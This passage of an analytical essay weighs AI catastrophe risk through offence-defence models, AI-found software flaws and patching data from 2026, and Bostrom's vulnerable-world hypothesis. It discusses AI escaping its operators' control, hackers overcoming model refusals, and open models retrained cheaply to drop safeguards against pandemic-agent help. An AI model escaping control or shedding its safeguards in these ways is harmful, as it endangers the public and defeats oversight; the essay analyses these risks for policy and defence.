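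Christiano lists eleven ways in which this could fail. He considers the most important to be that humans might not know how to build aligned AI, in which case they could not copy a strategy that depends on having one. Solving the control problem removes this failure. Some of the others would remain:

- Humans need food, clean air and protection from disease, and machines do not, so a hostile AI could make threats that humans cannot copy.
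- A small group could threaten to destroy the world unless it got half of everything. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat.
- Someone who does not mind risking everyone's life can use dangerous methods that careful people avoid.

Christiano thinks recklessness is the least worrying of these, because it is much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. He allows that new technology could change this. Overall, he believes the assumption is close enough to true to be useful, though not strictly true. He also notes that a large majority need not copy a minority's harmful strategy, because it can stop the minority from using it.

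The symmetry argument is about how people divide a fixed total, but extinction destroys the total. If a hostile AI releases something that would kill everyone, the other 99 groups may be able to do the same, but that would save nobody. Their greater resources protect them only if they can use them for defence, so it still matters how many resources defence takes.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2023) looked for past shifts in the balance between attack and defence and found few. The yearly rate of deaths in war, as a share of world population, varied enormously between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords to aircraft. The cost of computing has fallen by seven orders of magnitude since the 1970s, and hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by six orders of magnitude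 without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Tabarrok concludes that anyone who expects AI to be different has to show why.

He suggests that the balance is stable because everyone who attacks must also defend. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and a hacker needs secure computers. In a later piece, *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, he adds that a new threat makes defenders spend more, and that they can afford to spend more when more is at risk. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the carrier's owner would pay for any protection that cost less than the ship.

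Cullen O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, replies that deaths in war do not measure the balance. Strong defences can prolong a war and so increase deaths, as they may have done in the First World War. The territory that states hold might be a better measure, and it has changed a great deal. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land. O'Keefe is almost certain that the four largest groups 100,000 years ago held far less than 1%.

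He also argues that even a short period in which attack is easy could be fatal. A people that its neighbours wiped out gained nothing from the fact that defence later became easier. Moreover, the deadliest wars have become deadlier. Before 1600 no conflict killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people worldwide, and since then several have done so each century. (A reader suggested another explanation for this: wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population, but hardly affected the global rate.)

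O'Keefe has the stronger argument about extinction. A long record without extinction is some evidence that it is unlikely, but only survivors can keep such a record, and for most of that period nobody had the means to kill everyone. Tabarrok's explanation for the stability is more useful than his graph. O'Keefe observes that an AI might not need to protect itself from a weapon that harms only living things, whereas a human attacker usually would. If every AI obeys its owner, every attack comes from people who have to live in the world afterwards, so Tabarrok's reason for expecting restraint applies to all of them except those willing to die.

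Restraint also depends on whether attackers expect to be caught. Naci Cankaya's 2026 essay *Multipolar Civilisation Depends on Maintaining an Attacker's Dilemma* argues that people can stop attack from being the best policy without a single ruler to enforce the peace. If a plotter has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of being caught, a punishment more than four times as large as the gain will deter the plot. Large plots are easier to discover because they leave more traces and more people can report them. Obedient AIs could weaken this protection by replacing human accomplices. Punishment also cannot deter someone who expects to kill everyone able to impose it.

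Timing also matters. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper that considers many superintelligences likely to be safer for humanity than one, bases its models on how long an attack takes to develop, how long the defence takes and how far the defender lags behind.

Suppose that an attack takes six months to develop and the defence takes four. If the defenders start three months after the attacker, they finish a month too late, but if they start one month after, they finish a month early. A lead of a few months, like those that now separate developers, could therefore decide the outcome either way.

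### How small risks add up

Defenders have to succeed every time, and how demanding this is depends on how many attempts there are. Let n be the number of actors who own a dangerous AI, q the chance that any one of them releases a hostile AI in a given year, and d the chance that the defence stops a release. "Hostile" here covers both an AI that has escaped control and one that obeys a hostile owner. The yearly risk of disaster is then

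1 − (1 − q(1 − d))^n.

If 20 actors each have a 1% chance of a release per year, about ten releases can be expected over 50 years. A defence that stops 90% of releases would let one through on average, and the chance that at least one gets through is about 63%. That chance falls to about 10% if the defence stops 99% of releases, and to about 1% if it stops 99.9%.

The formula assumes that releases are independent and that any release the defence does not stop is fatal, and the result depends heavily on both assumptions. If the 90% is instead the chance that the defence stops every release, with a 10% chance that it stops none, the risk over 50 years is about 10% rather than 63%, because releases after the first no longer add to the risk. This may be closer to the truth if Tyre is right that the outcome depends on whether there is one undefended front.

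The second assumption is too pessimistic about extinction, because most attacks that got past the defence would probably leave survivors. If only one in a hundred of them killed everyone, the 63% risk would fall to about 1%, although the world might still suffer several terrible disasters. The formula also keeps d constant, whereas defenders would learn from each attack they survived and attackers from each one that failed.

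Solving the control problem mainly affects q. Suppose nine out of ten releases would be accidents in which an AI escaped its operator's control, and the tenth would be deliberate. If every developer then adopted a control method that kept working, q would fall from 1% to 0.1%. Under the original assumptions and with a defence that stops 90% of releases, the risk over 50 years would fall from 63% to about 10%. But if AI became cheap enough for 200 actors to own a dangerous system instead of 20, the risk would return to 63%, even though every AI did what its owner wanted.

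## Software vulnerabilities, where the balance has been modelled and measured

In computer security, attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, often with the same AI models. Barten and Martin rated the field as moderately favouring offence, but the advantage can shift between the two sides as both spend more. Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled how this could happen, and in 2026 AI companies, government agencies and software maintainers published enough figures to test parts of the model against events.

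### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

A fixed balance of 3:1 implies that an attacker needs to spend three times as much as the defender, however much the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the ratio may instead change with the defender's spending. Using a fixed ratio also means treating every attack as a clear win or loss, but a cyberattack may succeed only in part, or only with luck.

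They start instead from a contest success function, a tool that economists use to study competition. It relates what each side invests to how well the attacker can expect to do:

E[S] = F(A, D)

A is the attacker's investment, D is the defender's, and S is a measure of the attacker's success, such as the area of land an army captures. E[S] is the average S the attacker can expect. Investment can mean money or a capability, such as the number of tanks or the ability to find software flaws.

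The function gives two measures of the balance:

- Ratio-for-success fixes how much success the attacker wants. It divides the defender's investment by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect that much. A higher number means that attack is easier, the reverse of the 3:1 convention.
- Success-from-a-ratio fixes the ratio of the two investments and gives the attacker's expected success. If the defender invests R times as much as the attacker, it equals F(D/R, D).

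Both measures can change as D grows. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, growing investment on both sides first helps attackers and later helps defenders. For example, an attacker can go round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall that covers all of it is worth far more than twice as much. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defence would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

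Their model of ground invasions has the same pattern. Only so many troops can usefully fight in one place, so a large enough army can hold every part of a front at close to full strength. In 1944 the Allies deceived Germany about where they would land, and Germany had to spread its forces over many possible sites. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended all the likely beaches more easily.

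### A model of undiscovered flaws

A "zero day" is a software flaw that an attacker has found but the developers and users have not. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz used four zero days in Windows. If defenders find a flaw first, they can fix it, so both sides benefit from searching.

Let N be the number of flaws in a system, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. The expected number of zero days then follows in three steps:

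1. The attacker finds min{N, A} flaws, which means A of them, or all N if A is larger than N.
2. The defender finds min{N, D} flaws and misses the rest, so the share missed is (N − min{N, D})/N.
3. Because the discoveries are unrelated, this share is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker finds.

Multiplying the attacker's discoveries by that chance gives

E[S] = min{N, A} · (N − min{N, D})/N.

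For a system with ten flaws, the results are:

| Attacker's effort | Defender's effort | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

When both sides make little effort, they rarely find the same flaw, so nearly everything the attacker finds is useful. As effort grows, the attacker finds more flaws, but the defender has already removed more of them. If both sides make equal effort, the attacker does best at an effort level of 5 and gets nothing at 10.

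The ratio-for-success follows the same curve. To expect one zero day, an attacker needs an effort of about 1.1 when the defender's effort is 1, but only 2 when the defender's is 5. When the defender's effort is 9, the attacker has to find all ten flaws, and above that no amount of effort is enough.

The last two rows of the table show that the number of zero days an attacker can expect depends heavily on who gets a better tool first. An attacker with five times the defender's effort can expect 4.5, compared with 0.5 if the defender has the better tool.

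The expected number of zero days can make a nearly complete defence look better than it is. If each side finds exactly nine of the ten flaws, that number is only 0.9, the same as when each finds one. But the attacker still has a 90% chance of having found the single flaw the defender missed, and one flaw may be enough for an attack.

Overlap between the two sides' discoveries helps the defender. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so searching for them does little to stop attacks. In the model, his argument holds when effort is low. AI could increase the overlap if both sides use similar AI models that find similar flaws. In the extreme case, where each side finds the same five flaws out of ten, the attacker gets no zero days instead of 2.5. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered the short-term effect of automated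 searching ambiguous, since more effort might help attackers while more overlap would help defenders.

### What has to be true for defenders to win in the end

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are sufficient for offensive-then-defensive scaling, though it can also occur without them:

- Local defence superiority: where the defender has full coverage of a point, an attack on that point achieves almost nothing.
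- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker covers at least one point much better than the defender does, and gains from it.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any.

In the software model, each point is a flaw, and covering it means finding it. Defensive saturation is the condition most likely to fail in other kinds of conflict. According to the same paper, missile defence probably cannot meet it.

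Defenders may not win in the long run for software either, because developers keep writing new code. Suppose new code adds ten flaws each year and defenders then remove 90% of the flaws present. The number left after each year's removals settles at about one, or at ten if defenders remove only half. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers add them.

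Late patches undermine local defence superiority. In the model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice somebody has to write a patch and every user has to install it. If defenders find 90% of flaws, write patches in time for 80% of those, and get the patches onto 70% of machines, they close only about half of the openings (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

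Some machines never get patched. Critical sectors such as energy still use old systems that were never meant to be connected to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. These systems may be difficult to patch or unable to run modern protections. Searching harder for flaws won't secure them unless their owners also replace or disconnect them.

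### What AI found and how much people fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find zero days and work out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave access through Project Glasswing to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other companies, and to partners who work on open-source software. It wanted defenders to search before attackers had a similar tool. In the offence–defence model, searching first is the difference between 0.5 and 4.5 zero days.

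By May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and identified 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic and six independent firms checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed more than 90% of those. One was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and its developers have since fixed it.

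Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities* reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with a different Claude model. If most of the increase came from the better model, N is less fixed than the formula implies. A defender who has removed every flaw that one AI can find may have many more to remove when a stronger AI arrives, and the advantage could return to whoever uses the stronger AI first.

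Fixing has been much slower. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, tracks the public ledger in which Anthropic records its discoveries. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In eight weeks, findings had risen by nearly 12,000 and fixes by 15.

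Maintainers had fixed 217 of the 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, but this rate is unfair to them because Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the findings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the 7,349 findings that were public. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn reports, there were 5,276. Maintainers had fixed 217 of these and knew about another 4,866, so they had fixed about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

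Even 4% is probably too low. Garrity traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone exceed the ledger's total, so the ledger evidently omits flaws that partners fix in their own products. Large companies with paid security teams seem to be keeping up far better than open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers.

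Checking reports takes a lot of human work. Poireault reports that in October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It then released a scanner that maintainers can use to check their own code, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November the project had judged 25 of them, rejecting 19 and rating the other six as low severity.

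Garrity takes the curl results as evidence that Anthropic overstates its accuracy, which Anthropic puts at 94.2%. The results may also reflect that curl is close to saturation. People have searched its code for decades, so a powerful AI might find little of importance there. One project is too little evidence to settle the matter, and nine reports were still waiting for a decision.

Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, over a fifth of the public findings. VulnCheck attributes this to delay, because the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw. If so, different searchers are finding many of the same flaws, contrary to the model's first assumption. This helps defenders when the other searcher fixes the flaw, but an attacker could rediscover it just as easily while it waits for a patch.

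Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws that Garrity traced to Anthropic. Garrity concludes that the danger has been smaller than Anthropic's announcements implied. But the number exploited would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the programme.

### The race after a patch appears

Developers usually keep a new flaw secret for 90 days or until a patch is ready. Publishing the patch protects everyone who installs it, but it also helps attackers identify the flaw, which remains on unpatched machines. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to work backwards from patches to the flaws they fix, according to *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The research firm Gartner had warned in May that the time between a patch and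 an attack had collapsed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

Defenders typically patch flaws much more slowly than attackers can exploit them. The credit-rating agency Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to an October report that Poireault's article links to. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a conference at which an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said that an AI agent had found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes in an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The hacker had given the agent only rudimentary instructions. Three months is more than 1,400 times as long as 90 minutes. The comparison is loose, since one figure comes from a single attack and the other is typical of many flaws, but no plausible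 correction would close the gap.

Defenders who rush to patch flaws face a different risk, because the patches can cause outages. In November the Associated Press reported a series of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on patching. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that websites around the world use, and some systems did not restart properly after engineers applied the patches.

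TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) lists different official explanations for the other failures, including a server bug at Microsoft and overloaded old equipment at the aviation agency. The evidence therefore connects only one of the major outages to flaws that AI had found. Even so, former security officials warn in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026) that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause downtime if engineers are careless. A hospital or power company may reasonably test a patch for weeks before installing it, and remains exposed until then.

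### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined programs that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The security company Infrawatch has found tools of this kind running on 8,105 machines (Infosecurity Magazine, *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*).

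Japan has some of the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received 2,094 since April, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. Many of the attacks are thought to have involved AI. But reports can outnumber attacks, because one attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports.

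The model of undiscovered flaws explains little of this rise. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers used, and Infosecurity Magazine lists default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems among them. An attacker who can log in with a leaked password does not need a zero day. AI has made it easy to try every known weakness on every target, so attackers now find organisations they used to overlook.

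The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Automated attacks also create a lot of unusual traffic, which makes them easier to detect. Johnson writes that Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. This would be a large case of offensive-then-defensive scaling, with the attacks forcing owners to repair or replace their worst systems. The NCSC does not expect the pressure to ease. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

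Better control of AI would have prevented few of these attacks. The models did what their users asked, and where a developer had trained one to refuse, the hackers easily overcame the safeguards. A perfectly intent-aligned model would have served the hackers at least as well. Training a model to refuse criminals is a modest form of value alignment, and those refusals are hard to enforce once anyone can download and alter the model.

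### Software with a mathematical proof

Patching removes flaws one at a time. For some programs, researchers can instead write a mathematical proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires, and have a computer check every step. Within the limits of the specification, N is then zero, so attackers find nothing however long they search. If developers could do this for most important software, they would achieve saturation without having to find each flaw before attackers do.

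Proving code correct already works for small programs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later paid for tests on an unmanned helicopter whose computer ran seL4. The testers gave hackers control of one part of the computer, but the hackers could not break into the parts that flew the aircraft. Firefox has included some cryptographic code with computer-checked proofs since 2017, although the rest of the browser still contained the 271 flaws that Mozilla found with Mythos.

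The main obstacle has been the labour required. The seL4 proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for the roughly 40 million lines of the Linux kernel would take about 90,000 person-years. But AI can now write very long computer-checked proofs in mathematics. Because a proof can be checked without trusting its author, developers could accept proofs from an AI that they would not trust to write secure code unaided. If AI cuts the labour a thousandfold, the Linux proof would take about 90 person-years, which a large company could manage.

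A proof that software is correct holds only if its assumptions do. When Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems in 2017, they found 16 bugs, all in parts the proofs assumed were correct, such as the specifications, the checking tools and the unverified code around the core. Hardware can also violate these assumptions. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let programs read data they should not have been able to access, even if the software was correct.

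A proof also doesn't stop an employee from giving away a password. Among large organisations in the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents began through public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or remote services. Proofs would help mainly with public-facing applications and remote services. Verified software could bring saturation to the most important parts of a system, such as the code that separates a power station's controls from its office network. It is unlikely to do so soon for everything connected to the internet, and old machines would still have to be replaced.

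### Could a cyberattack kill everyone?

A cyberattack can kill only through the machines it affects. Its effects can spread widely because many organisations depend on the same suppliers. In October, ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, hit the Japanese cloud company IDC Frontier and cut off 495 clients, according to The Straits Times' *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed*. The food company Nissui, one of those affected, had to stop shipments of frozen food to 1,200 business partners. An attack that shut down electricity, water and food distribution in many countries for months could kill very many people, especially in cities.

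Even a widespread cyberattack would be very unlikely to cause extinction. In 1950 about 2.5 billion people lived in a world with almost no computers, and hundreds of millions of people today live on small farms that could produce some food without them. The attacker would have to keep systems down for years while engineers disconnected the affected machines, restored old copies or went back to manual controls. A complete attack would also cut off the electricity and networks that the attacker needs to continue it.

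Few hackers want to cause human extinction. Experts told The Straits Times that the attackers in Japan and South Korea were mostly after money, and criminals who demand a ransom need victims who are alive and able to pay. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change the basic goals of hostile actors.

The judgement could change if machines did most of the world's farming, transport and policing. People might lose the skills and tools to manage without them, and an attacker who took over millions of armed robots could use them to kill people directly. Even then, the security flaw would only give the attacker control of the robots, which would do the killing.

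Cyberattacks matter more for extinction because they can make other routes to it easier. A hacker might feed false warnings into a nuclear command system, steal research on dangerous pathogens, or disable the networks that detect an outbreak. Stealing an AI model could be just as serious, because the thief can retrain the copy to drop its safeguards. Even if every developer had used a reliable method of control, the theft would still give an obedient and very capable AI to a group that none of them would have chosen to serve.

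An estimate of the remaining risk should therefore give cyberattacks almost no weight as a separate cause of extinction. The probabilities of nuclear war, engineered disease and hostile use of AI should already include the risk that cyberattacks add, so listing it separately would count it twice.

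## Bostrom's thought experiment of a nuclear weapon anyone can make

A cheap, very powerful weapon with no defence against it would be far more dangerous than any cyberattack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines such a weapon by changing a fact of physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the process behind reactors and atomic bombs. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

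Szilard would want to keep the discovery secret, but other physicists would soon have the same idea. If he asked them to stop publishing without telling them why, few would listen, and if he told them, he would spread the secret. Even if he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, it couldn't explain the ban, so the physicists it dismissed would speculate about the reason until some of them guessed it. Scientists abroad would discover the method independently. Confiscating all the world's glass, metal and batteries would be hopeless. People would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen, and the survivors would abandon the remaining cities and live under constant surveillance.

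That is Bostrom's optimistic version. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed too far for anyone to assemble a bomb. The knowledge survives, so the danger returns once people can make glass and electricity again. But even in this version humanity does not die out, because the destruction stops once there is no working society to supply the bomb's parts.

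### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which describes the present world, has three features:

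- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their security is at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

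Bostrom defines "devastation" as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is about 1.2 billion people, so some 7 billion would still be alive. He sets the threshold there because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes in government, and a disaster well short of extinction might. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but doesn't develop it. Someone could therefore accept the main hypothesis and still think extinction very unlikely.

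Bostrom does not argue that the hypothesis is true. He considers the question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Why devastation follows | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A weapon is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will use it | "Easy nukes", the weapon made of metal and glass |
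| 2a | A few powerful actors can cause devastation and have incentives to do it | "Safe first strike": a state can destroy all its enemy's nuclear weapons at once, so each side fears waiting |
| 2b | Very many people gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the harm adds up | "Worse global warming": the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people decide to use it because they think the benefits are greater | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter |

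Of these examples, only the strangelets would be certain to kill everyone. Physicists consider that outcome extremely unlikely, but their calculations can be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists predicted an explosion of 6 megatons. It reached 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and Bostrom thinks it lucky that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation instead of that one.

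Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm each use does. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb after a year's work. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead release a disease that killed billions, a single group could bring down civilisation, and Bostrom expects this would happen within a few years.

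With easy nukes, hundreds of people would each have to destroy a city, but they would not need to cooperate or even know of each other. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the part of the apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter. In a world of 8 billion, that is over 8,000 people.

Bostrom also makes a rough guess about how destructive such inventions might be. If a technology lets an average person easily kill at least a million people, the maximum death toll may be about equally likely to be a million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. On those odds, one in five such inventions would let an individual cause extinction. But the guess reflects ignorance about the size of the harm, and it assumes that someone has already made the invention.

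### What controlled AI would change

Suppose a black ball exists and researchers would reach it in 200 years at the present pace. If controlled AI made research ten times as fast, they would reach it in 20 years. The AI might speed up protective inventions just as much, but parliaments and treaty negotiations would not become ten times as fast, so the world would have much less time to leave the semi-anarchic default condition.

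Controlled AI could also improve the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom recommends differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, one reader suggested changing the urn metaphor so that some white balls lighten the colour of the balls still in the urn, as a century of medical progress has reduced the danger from a man-made pandemic. But somebody has to choose to work on protection first, and Bostrom warns that differential development won't be enough if destruction keeps its advantage even when technology is fully developed. In that case, offensive-then-defensive scaling would never reach its defensive stage.

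An obedient AI makes the problem worse when its user wants destruction. If a billion people each had an AI that could design a black-ball weapon, and one in a million of them wanted to use it, a thousand people would have both the motive and the means. At present such people usually lack the skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came closer than most to having it. In the mid-1990s it had over 10,000 recruits, including trained scientists, and its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. Their chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than they had hoped, and an intent-aligned AI would have given them better advice on how to carry out those attacks.

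### Nielsen's argument against alignment as the main goal

The physicist Michael Nielsen draws a conclusion about AI research from this. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the main danger of superintelligence is the power it gives, whoever or whatever controls it. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. This is narrower than Bostrom's black ball, which may be expensive and difficult to make. His argument has five steps:

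1. Deep knowledge of nature is useful for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern medicine, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons.
2. People will build AI that understands nature deeply, because the benefits are immense. It will discover dangerous facts close to the useful ones.
3. Restrictions on what AI reveals won't last. Armies and open-source developers will reject limits that suit consumer products, and removing limits is cheap. A team that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.
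4. Dangerous abilities will therefore spread, even if every AI does what its owner wants.
5. Alignment research makes AI more useful and more profitable, so the dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

Nielsen's example of the last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely popular product, and that success helped start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen calls it a fallacy to confuse controlling a superintelligence with being safe from it. He compares the problem to fire safety, which requires fire-resistant buildings and fire brigades as well as safe matches.

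The first four steps are convincing if a recipe for ruin exists. The fifth has to be weighed against the harm that alignment prevents. Suppose alignment research cuts the risk of extinction by rogue AI from 10% to 2%, but raises the risk from deliberate misuse from 3% to 5% because dangerous discoveries come sooner. The total would fall from about 13% to about 7%, so the research would still be worth doing. If no recipe for ruin exists, the risk from misuse would hardly rise. Nielsen accepts that a safe superintelligence has to be aligned. But he argues that companies will pay for alignment anyway, so people who want to help should work on institutions and defences that no company has a reason to fund.

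One reply to *ASI existential risk* on LessWrong suggested aligning AI with a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't handle. People have often seen such dangers early. Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction before anyone had discovered fission, and biologists are already warning against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. A superintelligence should be at least as good at foreseeing harm. But an AI that follows this principle against its owner's orders is value-aligned, not just obedient. The principle also protects people only if every developer adopts it, which Nielsen's third step gives reason to doubt.

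Another reader argued for a singleton on the grounds that institutions and defensive technologies can only buy time, whereas an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. Steve Byrnes similarly told Nielsen that if a singleton is coming, alignment is the goal. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that the market supplies it well. His answer is weak here, because a misaligned singleton could kill everyone and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

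In the best of the replies, the author agrees that control doesn't decide whether superintelligence is dangerous, but thinks it does decide what people should do about it. They may have to stop building superintelligence if they can't control it, but if they can, they should concentrate on getting companies and countries to coordinate. Solving the control problem would then be valuable even in a vulnerable world, because it would give people a tool to protect themselves.

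### Controlled AI as a police force

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks only the last two could work in general. Preventive policing, in which states intercept anyone who begins to prepare an act of mass destruction, is the most important for Type 1 vulnerabilities.

He illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI interprets the recordings in real time. If the AI flags something suspicious, a human officer reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output. It would work only if its AI reported truthfully and no outsider could take it over, so solving the control problem would make it much more feasible.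 A capable AI could also replace most of the officers.

The system would have to be extremely accurate. If 8,000 people wanted to use such a weapon and the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would succeed. With easy nukes, the world would lose about eight cities. If one use of the weapon could kill everyone, the system would have to stop all 8,000 people.

False alarms would be just as serious. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag 8 million people, or a thousand for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. Even then, the system could wrongly flag no more than one innocent person in 10,000.

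One country that refused to take part could become a haven for plotters, so strong global governance would be necessary too. The system might have to exist before the weapon does. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. This might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since whoever controlled the system could switch it on.

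Bostrom also warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion, majorities could impose their way of life on everyone else, and a captured world government might never allow an alternative. One LessWrong reader expected the surveillance system's operators to use it immediately to suppress all dissent. Obedient AI would increase this danger by replacing human officers, who can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. Whoever ran the system would have much of a singleton's power, including the power to set up a permanent tyranny.

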